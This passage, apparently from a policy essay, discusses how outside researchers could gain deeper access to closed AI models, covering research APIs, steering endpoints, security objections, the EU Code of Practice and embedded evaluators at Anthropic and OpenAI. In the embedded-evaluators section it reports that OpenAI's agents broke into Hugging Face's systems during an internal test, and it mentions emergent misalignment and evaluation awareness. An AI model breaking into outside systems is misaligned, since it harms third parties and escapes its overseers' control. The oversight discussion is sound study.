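People also use the same labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopts the three levels but puts raw reasoning at AL2. If a paper says only "we had AL1 access", readers can't tell whether the researchers saw the reasoning. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by listing the permissions they had.

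### Designs between a public API and the weights

A company can allow most of these experiments without letting anyone copy the model. It can do this through structured access, which gives approved researchers controlled access to parts of a closed model. The simplest form is a research snapshot, a version of the model that the company keeps running unchanged for approved users after withdrawing it from sale. A later team could then add a missing control to an earlier study. The company would have to freeze the serving software and hidden instructions as well as the weights.

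Providers could return the model's raw reasoning through the same endpoint and let researchers replace part of it before the model continues. Researchers could then separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning, or insert a placebo remark into the reasoning as a control.

The company could return log-probabilities only for answers that the researcher registers in advance, such as "Yes" and "No". This would be enough for most experiments on decisions and would expose far less than a full list. A patient user could still register new answers each time, collect the values for thousands of tokens, and work out the model's width from them. The company would therefore also need to limit how many answers one project can register.

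A steerable endpoint lets the researcher change a model's activations without seeing them. Each request would include a setting that suppresses evaluation awareness, and the researcher could switch it on for randomly chosen requests. Apollo Research asks for such endpoints wherever companies already use steering in their own tests. A serious weakness is that the company builds the steering vector, and the researcher can't check whether it also suppresses something else without seeing the prompts used to build it.

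In the most flexible design, researchers submit code to be run on the closed model. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, use these to write their analysis, and submit it to run on the real model and data. For example, a researcher could develop an activation-patching experiment on a small open model, have it run on the closed one, and receive only a table of effects.

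Limiting the size of results would protect the weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If each job could return at most one megabyte, exporting the whole model would take two million jobs. Smaller secrets would still fit into a single result. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights is fairly harmless, but that the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct parameters. Someone therefore has to review each request, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about refusals.

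Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether researchers could do interpretability work without seeing a model's internal values. One thought that researchers could still map which parts of the model matter. Another replied that any such map would reveal a good deal about the architecture.

### Objections and replies

Companies' main objection is that deeper access could expose their secrets. The RUSI report lists seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to credentials that still work after an evaluation has ended. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

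Advocates reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be the greater danger, because competitors regularly recruit them. These comparisons suggest the risk is manageable but don't measure it. Nuclear inspectors and auditors work within legal systems that punish breaches, whereas AI evaluators mostly rely on contracts.

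Copying is harder to prevent because it doesn't require special access. Developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, as Bucknall and Trager noted in 2023. Restricting a few approved academics' access to log-probabilities does little to stop a competitor that can buy millions of ordinary answers, though it is more useful against attempts to learn the model's architecture.

The risk of misuse is the strongest objection to some forms of access but hardly applies to others. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without refusal training to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, logs of everything evaluators do, and access only to what each person's task requires. Limiting access by task would resolve the objection in many cases. For example, a study of loan decisions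 needs log-probabilities and a stable version of the model, neither of which helps anyone carry out a cyberattack.

Outside evaluations also take staff time. Employees must set up secure access, answer questions and check results for sensitive details, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard agreements and a single contact person at each company. These would reduce the work for each project, but a company that accepted hundreds of academic projects would still need a permanent team. A research API takes a lot of work to set up but little for each user, so it suits academics better than individual arrangements do.

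Another objection is that evaluators who need a company's goodwill can't be fully independent of it. The company may pay them, decide what they see and choose whether to invite them back. Deeper access can make this worse, because an evaluator who works in the company's offices has more to lose. Outside funding and the right to publish reduce the dependence, and so would having someone other than the company decide who gets access. Bucknall and Trager proposed a board separate from the company's own research, or an independent organisation between developers and researchers.

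Some argue that researchers can study open-weight models instead of seeking deeper access to closed ones. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees rejected this because the best open models lacked the abilities they wanted to study. One example was variable binding, in which a user tells the model to let x and y stand for certain words and then continues the conversation using x and y. ChatGPT did this easily, while large open models struggled.

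Open models have improved greatly since then, and many of the best experiments on hidden behaviours and emergent misalignment use them. They are often the better choice for studying how language models work in general, since anyone can repeat the experiment. But even an open model as capable as the closed ones would have been trained differently and might behave differently. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in GPT-4o but not consistently in most of the open models tested. An experiment on another model therefore can't establish whether Claude Opus 5.5 treats two loan applicants differently.

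### Who is asking for access

Many of the advocates would gain from deeper access. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading AI companies on testing before release, and three people who worked there co-wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Academics would gain too, since access leads to publications. The main papers also share authors. Bucknall co-wrote the 2024 paper, and Casper co-wrote the one that defines the access levels. The papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

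Opponents of deeper access also have interests at stake. Casper and colleagues report that Google, when lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google also supported the RUSI project on the security risks of access, though the project's report argues that outside evaluation is essential. These interests don't settle which side is right. The comparisons in which black-box tools did better than white-box ones, and those in which they failed, are better evidence than either side's general arguments.

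### The EU's terms and the people they leave out

The most detailed official terms for access are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out how companies can meet some of their duties under the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign the Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3, but they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

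The Code is more precise about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Those four weeks would allow an experimenter to run a pilot, spread requests over several weekly cycles and repeat a failed test. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They also warn that the model may change during that period, so the tested version may differ from the released one.

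These terms concern evaluators who assess a model's risks by arrangement with the company. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Much of the AI literature calls both groups "third-party". Contracted evaluators often see a model before release, but the agreement can limit what they ask and publish. Independent academics choose their own questions and publish freely, but usually have the same API access as any customer.

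Academics also have different needs from evaluators, who have to find serious problems within weeks. An academic may need the same model version for two years, including peer review, and needs permission to publish prompts and answers so that others can check them. The programmes open to academics have mostly offered cheaper use of the ordinary service. In 2023, OpenAI's researcher access programme subsidised API use with credits. These helped with the cost of large samples, which a doctoral student raised as a problem in the interviews, but they paid only for more answers from the same endpoint.

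### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the debate moved from access to models to access to the companies that develop them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late for some risks. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The behaviour arose long before any release, so an evaluator who received only the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research, which is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

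In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving external researchers deeper access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised independent external auditors or evaluators.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, including that evaluators hold no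 equity in the company. Accenture may meet the equity condition and still have a commercial reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of the model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

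METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Requiring permission can bias the public record even if every review is accurate. If five of 20 reviews found a serious problem, and a company released all 15 favourable reviews but only two of the others, readers would see problems in 12 percent of reviews instead of 25 percent.

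Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks have whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, as long as they choose the questions themselves. A deeper flaw in the comparison is that Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't send its inspectors away.

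OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments by four organisations, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord. Mowshowitz accepts that this is plausible and hopes the first phase will lead to the fuller access Altman pledged.

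METR now works inside Anthropic and also assesses OpenAI. This could let it compare the two companies on the same tests, which few others can do, but it also concentrates a lot of knowledge in one small organisation. Nobody outside these arrangements can repeat an experiment that relies on internal access. Readers would have more reason to trust such a result if a second embedded team ran the same code separately, and if the evaluators published as much of the design as they could without revealing company secrets.

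### Usage terms and protection for independent researchers

A contracted evaluator has written permission for its tests, but other researchers depend on the company's usage terms. An experiment on harmful behaviour can look the same as an attempt to cause harm. Even asking a model for its reasoning can break the terms, as it can with Claude Fable 5.

Losing an account partway through can spoil a study. Suppose a researcher plans to send each of two harmful prompts 500 times, and the company suspends the account after 600 requests. If the researcher sent all of the first prompt's requests first, the groups contain 500 and 100 answers. If the requests were randomly interleaved, each group contains about 300, so the comparison remains fair, although its standard error is 29 percent larger than planned. A researcher who fears suspension may also avoid the most sensitive questions, and no experimental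 design can correct for that.

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue or suspend researchers who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous findings privately first. Hurel and colleagues cite two papers on this protection: *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) and *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The first paper found large differences between companies, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

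A safe harbour is much easier for a company to offer than a research API, and it would help academics who will never work at Anthropic. The difficulty is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. If the company decides this after reading the results, the safe harbour protects only researchers whose findings the company can tolerate. Registering a study in advance with a university or an independent body would give both sides a record of what the researcher intended.

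Protecting researchers from punishment does not give them log-probabilities, raw reasoning or stable model versions. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, gives researchers special access to data and systems so that they can look for problems regulators may not have considered. A similar right for language models would let academics choose which questions to put to a closed model, instead of leaving that choice to the company and the evaluators it invites.
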